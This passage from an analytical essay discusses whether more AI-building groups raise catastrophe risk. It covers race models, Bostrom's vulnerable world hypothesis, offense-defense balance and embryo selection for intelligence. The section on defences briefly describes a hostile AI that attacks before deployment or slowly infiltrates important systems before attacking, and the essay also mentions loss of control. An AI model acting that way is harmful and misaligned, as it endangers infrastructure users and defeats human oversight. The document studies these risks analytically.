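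A group that fears losing to a rival may take fewer precautions, so more groups can raise p as well as n. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner causes a disaster with probability 1 minus its safety level. Skill mostly decides the race when µ is high, but a team can gain a lot by skipping precautions when µ is low.

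The model also includes enmity, e, which measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, it doesn't care who builds the AI. At 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The authors then work out the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team could do better by changing only its own precautions. If nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own, every team chooses:

safety = µ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

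Doubling the number of teams therefore halves their precautions, unless µ is high enough that every team still takes full precautions. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas, for teams with the highest enmity, e = 1.

| What teams know | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 4, two teams | µ = 4, five teams | µ = 10, two teams | µ = 10, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
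| Nobody's skill | 50% | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 8% | 33% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 23% | 45% | 10% | 22% |

The risk in every row falls when skill matters more, because teams then gain less by cutting corners. Lower enmity also reduces the risk, and halving it would bring the figure in the first row down from 80% to 60%.

In this model, risk is always lowest when teams know neither their own skill nor their rivals'. A team has a reason to skip precautions if it knows that it is weak or that a rival is close behind. When enmity between teams is highest, knowing every team's skill is at least as dangerous as knowing only one's own. But it can be safer when enmity is low and skill matters little.

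More teams usually mean more danger, but five teams are safer than two when µ is 10 and each team knows only its own skill. Then only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. This exception matters little in practice because, at this level of enmity, five teams become safer than two only when µ passes about 7.3, and by then the risk has already fallen to about 2.5%.

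Unequal talent can make the race safer. When teams know each other's skill, the leader's level of safety equals its lead over the second team divided by e. A brilliant group far ahead of the others can take full precautions and still win, but it can no longer do so once its know-how spreads and the gap closes. Byrnes thinks a group with a long lead and excellent secrecy could use the time for testing, though he expects it to gain months at best.

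The model leaves out agreements between teams. In the model, knowledge about rivals does harm because teams use it only to decide how much safety to give up. The model can't represent the kind of common knowledge that John Schulman hoped the July 2026 letter would create. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims, and they warn that secrecy can hinder this by making trust harder to build. The model also stops once a team builds the first AI, so it cannot measure the danger from thousands of later ones.

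### Falling skill thresholds

Yudkowsky half-jokingly suggested a "Moore's Law for Mad Science", under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months (quoted in Futurist Speaker's *Is Moore’s Law for Mad Science Inevitable?*). The name refers to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals.

If the threshold fell steadily like this, the number of people above it would grow faster and faster. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so a threshold of 160 would leave about 250,000 of the world's eight billion people above it. Fifteen years later, the threshold would be 150, with about 3.4 million people above it. If one person in a million were willing to destroy the world, the expected number of people both willing and able would rise from 0.25 to 3.4. The starting threshold and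 the share of willing people are invented, but any similar figures would show the same acceleration.

Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is a more careful version of the idea. As quoted in *The vulnerable world hypothesis by Bostrom*, it holds that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments can't reliably stop individuals from acting, the world can't reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary widely. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity or a halving of world economic output for more than a decade, according to *Civilizational vulnerabilities*.

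One of his thought experiments is "easy nukes", a world in which anyone can make a nuclear weapon from ordinary materials. He expects that somebody would make one even if almost everyone refused. He writes that for any action, however immoral or self-defeating, "some residual fraction of humans" would choose to take it (quoted in the encyclopedia article *Vulnerable world hypothesis*).

Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is moving the world towards easy nukes, and worries about relying too much on governance to prevent this. Bostrom thinks a general solution would need far stronger policing and global government, which together would make it easier to oppress people. Bostrom's hypothesis is also very hard to test, because years without a catastrophe don't rule out a later one.

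Yudkowsky's law is also weak because nobody has measured the threshold, and most past attempts lacked something other than intelligence. Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists, and the bomb designers in the Nth Country Experiment would still have needed several hundred other people to produce the material. The law becomes more plausible if AI agents can supply the missing colleagues and practical skill. The largest developers may also lower the threshold for everyone else. Kembery describes a possible "slipstream effect", in which frontier models automate AI research and thereby rapidly reduce the compute others need to reach dangerous capabilities.

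### How more talent could lower the risk

Able people can also do safety research, and a safety method can help every group that adopts it, whereas a new group adds only its own risk. As long as the total risk is small, it is roughly n × p. Suppose that a new group joins n others and that its research cuts every group's risk, including its own, by a fraction x. The total changes from n × p to (n + 1) × (1 − x) × p, which is lower whenever:

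x > 1 ÷ (n + 1)

A sixth group therefore has to cut every group's risk by more than 17% to make the world safer, while a fifty-first has to cut it by only about 2%. Anthropic has defended building frontier models partly by arguing that this lets it do better safety research. The calculation favors this argument because it assumes that rivals adopt the new group's safety methods, that the group doesn't make them race harder, and that its staff don't leave to start more groups. If they started one more, the sixth group would need to cut risk by 29%.

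More able people could also strengthen defences. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (Otto and SammyDMartin, 2025) proposes protecting computer networks, public health and physical infrastructure against hostile AI, alongside AI safety and policy measures. It considers both an AI that attacks before it is deployed and one that slowly gets into important systems before attacking. Defence needs many people because each hospital or water company has to fix its own weaknesses, even after someone else has discovered how.

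Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about this approach because some technologies, such as biological weapons, appear much easier to use than to defend against. Clymer and colleagues accept that wider access could help defenders and keep power from concentrating, but they don't know whether attack or defence will have the advantage. They favour caution once AI can rapidly improve itself to the point of causing catastrophes, at least until somebody has shown that society can withstand them. Slowing the spread would also give developers time to settle on safety practices before more groups reach the frontier and coordination becomes harder.

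Having fewer groups lowers some risks and raises others. Barnett and Scher compare lightly regulated competition between companies with a project in which the US government races to control AI development worldwide. They rate the risk of misuse as high under competition and low under the government project. But they rate the risks of war and of lasting authoritarian rule as medium under competition and high under the government project. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as high in both cases. These ratings are their own judgements, which they use to argue for an international halt.

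### Making people more intelligent

Some writers want to increase the supply of talent by raising human intelligence. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated how much parents could raise a child's expected IQ by choosing among IVF embryos. They assumed that genetic tests could detect differences between sibling embryos with a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points. The best of ten embryos is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing it would add 11.5 points. Choosing the best of 100 would add about 19. Tests available so far predict much less than Shulman and Bostrom assumed.

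A small rise in average IQ would greatly increase the number of people with very high scores. If everyone's IQ rose by five points, nearly four times as many people would score above 160. Some of them would work on AI safety and others on making AI more powerful.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher who promotes technology for increasing human intelligence, argues that it would lower AI risk on balance. He says making superintelligence safe may be too hard for today's researchers, and more capable people might solve the problem or see the danger clearly enough not to build superintelligence. He accepts that they might also bring about dangerous AI sooner. Bostrom gives a reason to expect a net benefit in *Superintelligence* (2014). Developers can improve AI largely by trial and error, but they may get no second chance to make a superintelligence safe. Safety research therefore depends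 more on foresight, so greater intelligence should help it more than it helps the work of making AI more capable.

How strong this reason is depends on what limits AI development. If the main limit is compute, brilliant people will speed it up only a little and may help safety a great deal. If the limit is a few missing deep ideas, as Byrnes believes, the same people might find those ideas first. Higher intelligence also doesn't guarantee caution.

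Timing is a more immediate problem. A child conceived in 2027 would turn 25 in about 2053, later than the latest date Byrnes guessed for the next AI paradigm. Shulman and Bostrom also expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years. Enhanced researchers could therefore help mainly if AI progress is slow or governments hold it back for decades.

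### What decides the direction

Whether more talent raises or lowers the risk depends partly on where able people go. If they join the safety staff of existing developers, p can fall while n stays the same. If they start new groups, n rises at once, and p falls only if other groups use what the new ones learn. Adding groups raises the risk most if their mistakes are mostly independent, nobody can stop the careless ones, and the damage is irreversible. It can lower the risk if defences improve faster than attacks, or if a monopoly would be more dangerous than the extra competitors.

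Extra caution also reduces the total risk less when there are more groups. Suppose safety research cut each group's risk from 2% to 0.02%. With five groups, the total risk would fall from 10% to 0.1%, but with 10,000 groups it would still be 86%. If Byrnes is right about how many groups will be able to build a superintelligence, even an improvement this large in the average group's safety would not be enough. Safety would depend on a method so easy that even careless groups used it, on defences that worked after a group had failed, or on someone stopping most of the groups before they tried.
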